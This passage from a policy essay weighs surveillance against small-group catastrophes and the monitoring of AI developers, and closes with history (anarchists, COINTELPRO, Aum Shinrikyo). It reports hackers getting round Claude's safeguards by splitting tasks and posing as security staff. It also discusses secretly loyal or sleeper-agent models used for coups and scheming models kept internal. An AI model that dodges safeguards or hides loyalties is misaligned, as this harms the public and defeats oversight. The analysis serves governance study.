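To gauge how large N might become, Sotos searched a medical database for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which nearly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. These people have relevant skills, though he concedes that far fewer actually engineer organisms. But he thinks a few innovations could quickly bring N to 10,000. Even if q were then only one in ten million, the chance of catastrophe would reach 1% in about ten years.

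This result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups are independent. Suppose instead that all 1,000 groups depend on the same secret recipe, and that in one year out of 10,000 it leaks and they all use it. Each group's yearly chance is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year falls to 0.01%, about a thousandth of the earlier figure, and if the recipe leaks there are a thousand catastrophes at once. Real groups probably fall between these two cases, since they read the same publications, copy one another and face the same police. A failed attack could also change everyone's later chances by inspiring imitators or provoking a crackdown, which the basic formula doesn't account for.

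Uncertainty about q can also lower the risk. Suppose q is equally likely to be 1 in 5,000 for every group or zero for every group. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but the ten-year risk falls from 63% to 43%. Sotos writes that a spread of values around the same average makes survival less likely, and in his extreme case a single group is certain to act, which makes catastrophe certain. His claim is true if the groups differ from one another in known ways, but not if the uncertainty is about one value that all the groups share.

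Nobody has measured q, because no small group has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale. That record is only weak evidence that q is low. Even if 1,000 groups had possessed the means for 30 years and never used them, a 95% confidence limit would still allow q to be as high as 1 in 10,000, and nobody knows whether even one group has had the means. N and q are also linked, because as a technology spreads, the newcomers are likely to be less skilled than the people who already had it. Multiplying N by ten may therefore raise the risk by much less than the formula implies.

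The formula is best used to compare policies and to expose assumptions. Anyone who quotes a yearly risk from it has guessed both inputs.

### Are the means spreading?

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. History so far supports his doubt, since only nine states have nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima. Bostrom himself regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

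In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) calls the opposing view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation almost inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life but now takes the alternative seriously.

One argument for a friendly world is that if destruction were easy, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen answers that accidents produce only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones. His answer weakens the argument but doesn't show that an easy method exists, and he recognises that trying to prove it by finding one would be a very bad idea.

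AI could matter here by giving unskilled people expert knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. The AI companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

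The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. After the fact, they pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

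The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is good evidence against a huge effect on beginners using those models, but weak evidence about a moderate one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

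The work in the trial was easier than an attack would be in some ways, because participants received a working laboratory and the materials and did not have to join the separate tasks into one project. But the trial may also understate the danger, because the models are now more than a year old, the participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners partly needed to watch someone do the work. Trained biologists need other kinds of help, so the trial provides little evidence about the experienced authors whom Sotos counted. A model's advice might be more useful to them because they can tell when it is wrong.

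If AI raised every group's q by a factor of 1.4, the yearly risk in the 1,000-group example would rise from 9.5% to about 13%. But the risk depends much more on the starting value of q than on this increase, and no laboratory trial can measure that starting value.

The evidence that AI helps attackers is more direct for hacking, which needs no laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The hackers got round the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that did not work, so the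 hackers had to check them.

This campaign is relevant because of the labour the AI saved. If a few operators can do what used to take a team, groups that could never have hired the team can hack on that scale. The campaign isn't itself an example of a small group causing mass harm, since it aimed to steal information and apparently had a state's backing. The estimate of the AI's share of the work is Anthropic's own, and the company published few technical details that would let outsiders check its account.

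### Motive and punishment

Bostrom supports the premise about motive by arguing that, among a large number of people, a small fraction would choose any given act, however self-defeating, whether from hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and could not be deterred. He also notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

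Such people almost certainly exist, but the danger depends on how many of them are also capable. Learning to engineer a virus takes years of work among colleagues, and people who want to commit mass murder may be less likely than others to complete it. If so, multiplying the number of skilled people by the share of murderous people in the general population overstates the danger. A technology that removes the need for those years would weaken this protection, which is one reason AI's effect on beginners matters so much.

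Lessig accepts that devices of this kind will come and proposes reducing the demand for them. He had put the problem to a class, with the example of Australian scientists who inserted a gene into mousepox and produced a virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse. The students first suggested controlling science, reviewing publications and watching communications. They soon decided that this was futile, because people could hide the work in a remote place and the controls would destroy much of what makes a society free. One student then suggested removing the causes of rage. Lessig admits that some attackers can't be reasoned with, but a state can avoid creating more of them.

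Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from small groups by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing attackers a future technology would require to devastate civilisation. It might take thousands or just one, and he treats each tenfold step in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers is a change of about a third of one tenfold step. If the range covers four such steps, the change prevents devastation in only 7 or 8% of cases.

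The N-groups formula gives a very different answer. Halving N from 1,000 to 500 in the example cuts the yearly risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. Likewise, a monitoring system that stops half of all plots greatly reduces the risk if the formula is about right, but reduces it rather little on Bostrom's assumption. His assumption suits a technology so dangerous that any remaining attackers would probably be enough to cause a catastrophe. Partial measures look much better against less extreme dangers, which are the kind governments have some experience of.

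The premise about punishment is strongest for a lone attacker who expects to die. Groups are easier to deter, because they include people with doubts and often need suppliers, landlords or technicians who don't want to go to prison. Each member of the five-person team in Bostrom's example is a potential informer. The police may therefore learn of a plot because a member or helper fears punishment, even if the leader doesn't. But if AI replaces some of the helpers, there are fewer people who might back out or inform the police.

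### What seeing in advance would take

Bostrom calls the ability to stop individuals and small groups before they act "preventive policing". He illustrates an intense form of it with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that face in several directions. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can speak to the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. The names are presumably satirical, but Bostrom gives a serious estimate of the cost, at about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

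Bostrom worries that if a state waits for a black ball to appear before building such a system, it will be too late. A blogger might explain how to kill millions with a laboratory's result a week after it is published, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a ready-made tool of oppression that someone could switch on.

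He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people conventional because everything they say is on the record. Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve any access. He suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it took the place of a worse one begun in a panic. But he says almost nothing about how large the harms would be and gives no overall verdict. He writes that the argument's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

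A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often miss these qualifications. The commenter reads Bostrom as claiming that mass surveillance would be necessary only if there were a biological technology that could kill billions through a single misuse. The claim is conditional, as the commenter says, but the condition is broader. Bostrom also holds that a *general* ability to cope with inventions that empower individuals would require ubiquitous real-time surveillance worldwide.

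The demand for worldwide coverage is probably the weakest part of the conclusion. One state that protected its citizens' privacy would leave a gap, and Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other states would have to pressure or coerce it. If a government couldn't do this, its citizens would lose just as much liberty and still be exposed to attackers abroad.

An alternative to watching people is to make attacks less harmful. In Sotos's model, a good enough defence reduces the number of people who could end civilisation. He doubts that defences would arrive in time, since a government facing an engineered disease would have to detect it, develop a remedy and distribute perhaps billions of doses before it spread. Bostrom favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but Nielsen points out that markets undersupply protection because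 much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. These problems are reasons to spend public money on defence, but they don't show that surveillance would work better.

### From watching everyone to watching suppliers

Nielsen retells a story about Ted Taylor, who designed nuclear weapons for the United States. Taylor said he knew a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he refused to describe it. Most of the ingredients came from a hardware store, but one was plutonium oxide. Governments have not had to monitor every hardware store customer, because plutonium is hard to make and they control it.

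Bostrom's more modest proposals include the same idea. A state could allow a few closely monitored providers to make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He also suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories and tracking key equipment. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may give only temporary protection.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this to AI. To keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small rogue states, they propose that governments track advanced AI chips, much as they track uranium, and make sure that developers protect their model weights from theft. They would also encourage AI companies to detect and block malicious use, as some DNA suppliers refuse orders that match known pathogens. The state would concentrate on a small number of companies that are easy to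 find, and would not require individuals to wear tags.

Monitoring suppliers can work only if they are few and hard to replace. That is true of suppliers of the most advanced chips and, for now, of the most capable models. It stops being true once someone steals a model's weights or the developer publishes them, because others can then run the model where the developer can't see. It also becomes less true as weaker, cheaper models catch up.

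Suppliers must also be able to recognise a dangerous customer. A DNA company can compare an order with a list of known pathogens, but a request to an AI model may look harmless on its own, and the hackers in the 2025 campaign took advantage of this. Anthropic eventually detected them from activity on its own service, which supports monitoring at the supplier, but by then they had already broken into some of their targets.

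Detection of this kind requires the company to examine what its customers do. If the state monitors suppliers instead of the public, ordinary people are therefore still watched, though perhaps by a company. Officials who check only whether the company's safeguards work are monitoring the company, but if they also read its customers' conversations, the scheme again becomes a form of surveillance, mostly of people who have done nothing wrong. Even good information is of limited use unless someone has the authority to cut off a dangerous user quickly.

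Finally, the supplier must provide something that an attacker needs. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with only the internet completed the core tasks about as often as people with AI. If that remained true, an attacker whom an AI company turned away would lose little, and monitoring AI companies would prevent few attacks. The case for monitoring them as suppliers grows stronger as their models become more useful to attackers. A government that relies on this argument needs evidence that the models add something dangerous that people can't get elsewhere, and must update it as both the models and the alternatives improve.

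## The argument for watching the developers themselves

Some arguments for monitoring AI companies don't depend on an outside attacker, because the small group that might cause the harm is the developer itself. Its leaders could use its models to take power. It could run a dangerous model internally, where officials can't see it, or cause an accident that mostly hurts other people. It could also lose its models to a foreign state, or surprise its own government with what they can do. The arguments about these dangers rest on different premises and call for different information, though people often treat them as one.

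### Seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do all of their jobs would remove that check.

A head of state or a general could replace human personnel with AI systems that obey no one else, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. With secret loyalty, a system appears to serve the law while covertly working for someone else. With exclusive access, a few executives or officials keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a political campaign.

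Secret loyalty is the danger most directly tied to AI developers. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the research staff with AI. He tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty to its successor. The army then buys a later model, which passes its security tests and helps to carry out a coup. All of this could happen without any employee knowing about the loyalty. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but these laboratory demonstrations fall far short of showing that a loyalty could survive several generations of models.

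Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 AI companies could run between one million and ten billion AI workers. They divide the projected computing power of the largest company's hardware, about 10²³ operations per second, by estimates of the human brain's, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The result holds only if AI uses computing as efficiently as the brain does. They also say that the danger requires AI far more capable than that of 2025, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

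In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra considers whether a company could become more powerful than the state even without plotting to. The leading companies have been within a few months of one another. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of the same length will mean a much larger gap in capability. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of current progress. The army and police might then depend on a single supplier whose systems nobody else could check, or the company could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

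Cotra would require developers to sell any model they use internally. She would also require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop an executive from secretly changing this. A third party would have to verify both. But the duty to sell would also make dangerous models available to the small groups that governments want to keep them from.

The main weakness of the coup argument is that a company is physically vulnerable. It has no army, and the state can cut the power to its data centres and arrest its executives. Rivals with similar models could help the state defend itself. A coup would succeed only if the company gained a huge lead before anyone reacted. This is also a reason for monitoring, because the state can use its advantages only if it learns of the danger while it still has them. Davidson and colleagues add that leaders may consider seizing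 power only if they see a clear opportunity, so oversight could work partly by denying them that opportunity.

It is less clear whether monitors would find a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues concede that finding one could be very difficult, especially if the developer's technology is well ahead of its overseers'. They recommend examining the training data and code as well as the model, and having developers share how they use their computing power. Because a head of state could also attempt a coup, they want technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

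### Models in use before release

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to deploy their most capable systems internally first, and never to release some of them. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to a company if it uses the model itself than if it sells access. Keeping the model internal also prevents competitors from using it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

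Internal models may also have fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that developers often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may have permission to change the company's code or start training runs. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly speculating, because companies publish little about internal use.

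If companies use their most capable models before release, and with fewer restrictions, a law that takes effect at release misses some of the danger. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, is an example. It would direct officials to test for loss of control and for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and would let them request code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper find that its penalties apply only when a company releases a system to outsiders, so a company that kept a scheming model for its own use would face no penalty.

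They read the EU's AI Act more favourably. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and exempts only those developed and used solely for scientific research. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the European AI Office about July's Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test, though OpenAI may have done so out of caution rather than legal duty.

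Reports can also become outdated before the next one is due. California normally requires developers to summarize internal-use risk every quarter, and Kwon and Casper expect the same schedule under New York's RAISE Act. Neither state's law defines which changes to a system require an update between reports. A developer that modified an internal model every week would go through about a dozen versions in that time. In Europe, the developer decides whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment.

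A developer could object that internal use is ordinary research and development by its own employees, that it has a strong interest in tools that work, and that a duty to report every experiment would slow research without making anyone safer. This is a good argument against reporting every experiment, but it is much weaker for a model that can reach the internet or alter the systems that will train its successor. A law could therefore base the reporting duty on a model's permissions, which the company has to set anyway, and exempt most experiments.

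### How much AI research AI does

AI research itself is the internal use that matters most for the pace of progress. OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had one, by its own measurements. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also found no sustained doubling of the pace of development.

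These two findings are compatible. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest as slowly as before. The work then takes 1 − *s* of the original time, so the pace rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *s*)

The pace rises by only about 35% when *s* is 26%, and doubles when *s* reaches 50%. In real research, AI also helps with the work that people lead, which raises the pace further, but its own work takes time and computing power, which lowers it.

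Under the formula, raising the share from 90 to 95% doubles the pace, just as raising it from 0 to 50% does. A steadily rising share could therefore give little warning of a sudden acceleration, so officials would also need to measure the pace.

Officials would also need comparable figures. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and another developer might define "led" differently. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the advocacy group ARI has proposed a framework that would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. A common definition would make it easier for officials to interpret a sharp rise at one company. If disclosure were voluntary, a company could stop publishing its figures when they became alarming.

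### Accidents that mostly harm outsiders

The economic argument for inspection applies even to companies with good motives and ordinary levels of secrecy. A company will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the losses the company expects to avoid. If an accident would mostly harm other people, the company takes too few precautions unless the law makes it pay for the harm, and the law can't make it pay more than it has.

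Suppose an accident would do harm *H*, the company could pay at most *W*, and a precaution lowers the chance of the accident by *d*. The precaution is worth *d* × *H* to society, but only *d* times the smaller of *H* and *W* to the company. For example, if the harm is $10 trillion, the company can pay $1 trillion, and the precaution lowers the chance by 1 in 10,000, then the precaution is worth $1 billion to society and $100 million to the company. If it costs $300 million, the company will skip it, although it is worth more than three times that to society.

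The gap is probably larger in practice. Much of an AI developer's value comes from the profits investors expect, and a disaster would wipe out many of those. Victims may also be unable to prove what caused the harm. A bigger fine doesn't help, because the company couldn't pay that either. So the state has to require the precaution beforehand, and it can only enforce that rule if it can check whether the company has complied.

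Competition makes this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three in a million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control above 10% if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Competing companies face similar pressure, and the people who would bear most of the loss have no say in how much risk the companies take.

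A critic might answer that insurers, rather than officials, could inspect developers. If the law required developers to insure against the harm they cause, insurers would have a financial reason to examine safeguards. This could work well for moderate accidents. But insurers have limited funds, and they set prices using past losses, of which there are almost none here. They would probably exclude the largest disasters, which are the ones this argument is about.

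Officials may also not know what makes a developer safe. Hendrycks and colleagues think that good practice changes too quickly for licensing, and would instead presume a developer partly responsible if someone maliciously used its AI to cause significant harm. They still want mandatory government tests of safeguards, because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is secret and neither a developer nor its insurer could run the tests properly without it.

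### Theft and strategic surprise

Hendrycks and colleagues give a national security argument for knowing what developers are doing. They think advanced AI might suddenly give one country a decisive military advantage, for example by revealing the location of enemy submarines. A government caught unprepared would be in danger, whether the breakthrough happened abroad or a rival stole it from a company at home.

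Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a name modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival racing for dominance would sabotage the rival's project. It would begin with espionage, then might covertly corrupt training runs, attack data centres with malware and, as a last resort, bomb them. If every state expected this, none would try to race ahead. The arrangement depends on intelligence about rivals' projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

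They are pessimistic about keeping secrets from the most capable states. Doing so could take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese nationals at American companies. They would instead aim to protect against well-resourced terrorists and insiders, by requiring security tests that try to break into developers' systems and having security agencies help vet staff.

Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests that China may already be stealing model weights, which would give it fuller access to American models than the US government has. He gives no evidence of theft, but the comparison makes sense because official testers get only the access that developers allow.

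This argument favours intelligence agencies as monitors. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would replace voluntary access under the president's executive order with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties. Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes the Commerce Department as already fighting the intelligence agencies over who should supervise frontier models.

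Monitoring for strategic reasons could increase the danger. A government that learned it was behind might push its companies to take more risks, and a spy who mistook an ordinary data centre for a military project might provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that rivals could agree to inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine code on site and report only whether a facility is building a destabilising model. They call this speculative, and each side would have to trust an inspector that the other might have tampered with. But even a government that doesn't accept the theory of mutual sabotage has reason to check that its own companies guard their model weights, as long as the models are valuable and someone wants to steal them.

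### The case that existing law is enough

Opponents argue that AI developers are ordinary companies that already answer to the law. According to Asianet Newsable, Jay Clayton, who now leads the Super Intelligence Force, said in a television interview on 30 September that consumer protection and product liability laws, along with the Justice Department and other agencies, can address the harms AI causes. He compared AI with aviation, where the country promoted the industry and safety at the same time. The comparison gives his argument little support, because American officials certify aircraft designs and inspect airlines. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called on the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

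Zephyr Teachout makes a more thorough case in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that the threat of lawsuits deters companies every day from making dangerous products, partly because investors avoid products with large liabilities. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug makers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose its material risks. She argues that a special AI regulator would be easier for the industry to control than many state attorneys general and private plaintiffs.

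Her point about capture is a serious objection to any plan that relies on a single federal monitor. Her confidence in investors is less convincing, since they have put a lot of money into AI developers whose executives openly warn of catastrophe. Public offerings may be a better test of that confidence. Anthropic filed for one in October, according to a photo caption in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), so it will have to describe its risks to people who can sue if it misleads them.

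Liability works best when there is an identifiable victim, a provable cause and a defendant who can pay. A fraud or a faulty medical chatbot may well meet those conditions, but a successful coup would not, because the winners would control the courts. A company also could not pay in full for a disaster whose damages exceeded its assets. And nobody has grounds to sue over a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, made a similar distinction before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he would apply liability to current harms, but considers systems that their own makers can't control a more fundamental problem.

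Even where liability works, someone has to find out what happened. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record. Victims could learn from an incident report that they have a claim, and insurers could learn what to charge for. Monitoring would then strengthen the existing law that Clayton and Teachout rely on. Teachout also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers' lawsuits and would add safety laws to existing ones. She mainly objects to a new regime that replaces the old law or exempts companies from it, so her objection would largely not apply to a reporting duty that did not limit lawsuits.

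Clayton's position has also changed. On 17 October he said the public wanted government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that his group was considering mandatory incident reports. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the group had earlier demanded disclosure without specifying a penalty. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that on 4 November Emil Michael promised a public account of every federal law that applies to AI developers. Such an account would help settle how much current law covers, especially if it listed the laws that let officials demand information before anyone is hurt.

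### Which monitor for which danger

| Danger | What a monitor needs to see | Who is best placed to look |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | Training data and code, orders given to AI research systems, who can use unrestricted models, how the company divides its computing power | Auditors who answer to the legislature as well as the executive |
| Unseen internal use | Models in use and their permissions, incidents, AI's share of research and its effect on the pace | A technical agency with continuing access |
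| Accidents that harm outsiders | Tests of safeguards, near misses, the company's ability to pay | A safety inspectorate, with insurers for smaller losses |
| Theft and strategic surprise | Results of attempted break-ins, signs of intrusion, vetting of staff, intelligence on foreign projects | A security agency |

Some of these choices conflict. The NSA knows how foreign hackers work, but it answers to the president and works mostly in secret, so it is a poor safeguard against a coup by the executive. Courts and insurers need incident reports they can read, but a detailed public report might show a thief where a developer's defences are weak. Companies would also find it harder to capture several monitors than one, but having several would mean more paperwork.

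A government with few technical staff could start by collecting a current list of a developer's internal models, with what each model can do, what it has permission to do and who can use it. This list would help with all four dangers. A well-run developer would need one for its own security, so providing it should take little extra work. But a thief could use the list to choose what to steal, so the agency that held it would have to protect it about as carefully as the developer protects its weights.

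## How fear of small groups expanded the monitoring of people

Inspecting a few AI companies would be a narrow kind of monitoring. When governments acted on the fear of small groups in the past, they mostly watched individuals, and far more of them than the groups contained. They did this in the campaign against anarchists before and after the First World War, in the FBI's covert programmes against American political movements, and in the collection of telephone records after 11 September 2001. Japanese police made the opposite mistake of monitoring too little, and the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, and plots that police quietly stopped leave less of a record than abuses do.

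### Anarchists

Some anarchists of the late nineteenth century believed in "propaganda by the deed", which meant killing rulers or bombing public places to inspire revolt. Newspapers and many officials imagined a worldwide conspiracy to destroy civilisation. *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) reports that anarchists killed seven monarchs, presidents and prime ministers between 1894 and 1912, more rulers than any other terrorist group in history. But it counts only about 160 deaths outside Russia from 1880 to 1914, fewer than five a year, and finds hardly any conspiracies of any size. The toll was much higher in Russia, where political killers murdered about 4,000 people in 1906 and 1907. One historian attributes at least half of those deaths to anarchists.

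In 1898, an Italian anarchist stabbed Empress Elisabeth of Austria to death in Switzerland. European governments responded by holding a secret conference in Rome, the first international meeting on terrorism. The conference promoted a rule denying assassins of heads of state the usual protection from extradition for political crimes. It also spread a French system for describing faces so precisely that police anywhere could recognise a suspect. A French delegate likened the system to a "universal eye". In two unrecorded meetings, police officials agreed to exchange more information.

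Leon Czolgosz, who called himself an anarchist, shot President McKinley in 1901. The United States then barred anarchist immigrants and gave its presidents full-time protection. In 1904, ten states signed a secret protocol in St Petersburg, agreeing that each would set up a central anti-anarchist office and that their police forces would deal with one another directly. Britain, France, Italy and the United States did not sign. An anarchist from Paterson, New Jersey, had killed King Umberto of Italy in 1900, and the town's police chief told reporters that no anarchists lived there. This gave Italy its own reason to act, and it sent policemen to recruit informers in cities from New York to Constantinople.

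Some of this monitoring worked. Italian police found several bombs in an anarchist barber's shop in 1906, and two weeks later found three more beside a railway line the king was due to use. Jensen gives police intelligence some of the credit for the near disappearance of anarchist terrorism in Italy after 1900, but he can't identify any particular attack that the Rome or St Petersburg agreements stopped.

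The police also caused some of the violence. An Italian officer in London paid an informer, who was later dismissed and used the money to buy a revolver and shoot at the king of Belgium. In Barcelona, Joan Rull took money to help the police find bombs that he had planted himself. Politicians such as Bismarck in Germany and Crispi in Italy used the fear of terrorism to pass laws with which they later suppressed socialist parties, though the socialists did not support it.

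Jensen thinks better policing only partly explains the decline. After 1900, Italy allowed unions and strikes, which gave angry workers another way to act on their anger, and stopped treating anarchists as a special enemy. Spain passed special laws, tortured prisoners and executed a well-known anarchist educator, and bombings and assassinations continued there.

The United States had its worst anarchist violence later. In June 1919, bombs exploded at officials' homes in seven cities almost simultaneously, and one damaged the house of the attorney general, A. Mitchell Palmer. He created an intelligence division under the 24-year-old J. Edgar Hoover, who compiled a card index of radicals. In November 1919 and January 1920, federal agents arrested several thousand people, many without warrants. Most were immigrants, whom the government could deport for belonging to an organisation, without proving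 that they had done anything. The agents found very few weapons. Louis Post, a senior official in the department that controlled deportations, cancelled well over a thousand of the warrants, and Palmer lost much of his credibility when the uprising he had predicted for 1 May 1920 did not happen.

That September, a bomb on Wall Street killed 33 people by Jensen's count. Several historians suspect a follower of the anarchist Luigi Galleani, but no court convicted anyone. Palmer had been right that a small group was building bombs, but his agents arrested thousands of people and still left at least one bomber free.

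### COINTELPRO

In 1956, the FBI under Hoover began a series of covert operations called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". Over the next fifteen years, the FBI directed them at the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, Black nationalists, and the student movement known as the New Left.

Some of these targets were dangerous. Klansmen murdered civil rights workers, and the Weather Underground, a tiny offshoot of the student movement, bombed the US Capitol in 1971. The Communist Party, the original target, was by then a fraction of its wartime size.

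Besides watching people, COINTELPRO agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, had people fired and encouraged rival groups to attack each other. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church, later counted more than 2,000 approved actions. Its staff report, *COINTELPRO* (1976), lists three purposes: protecting national security, preventing violence, and maintaining the existing social and political order. The last purpose could justify action against almost any critic of the government. For example, the FBI classed the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's nonviolent organisation, as a Black nationalist "hate group".

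The FBI's ordinary domestic intelligence was even broader. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) finds that the agencies investigated many people who were not suspected of a crime and collected information that had no legitimate use. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organisation, for about 25 years to see whether communists controlled it, even though an early report had found that the NAACP tended to avoid communists.

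Congress's auditors estimated that, of the FBI's 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, 1.3% ended in a conviction and about 2% gave the FBI advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. These figures suggest that the FBI's grounds for opening a file were poor. They don't prove that the work was useless, because an investigation can be worthwhile even if it clears the suspect.

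In March 1971, activists burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers. Hoover closed COINTELPRO within weeks, because of this exposure rather than official oversight. The Church Committee blamed the agencies for concealing improper activities, but also blamed presidents for ordering them to collect information about "subversive activities" without defining the limits. Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a secret court to approve national security wiretaps. The attorney general issued guidelines that required some factual basis for a domestic investigation.

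### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the 1980s as a yoga school in Tokyo. By 1995, it had about 10,000 members in Japan, a great deal of money and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who had decided to hasten the apocalypse. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a team led by a former US navy secretary interviewed leading members of the group, some of them on death row, about its weapons.

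Aum's biological weapons failed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports an estimate that the group brewed 450 tons of liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin. Members sprayed some of it from trucks near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, not even a member who slipped into a fermenting tank. The group's anthrax came from a harmless vaccine strain. Its chemists did succeed in making sarin, a nerve agent, which Aum released in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that the two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands more ill.

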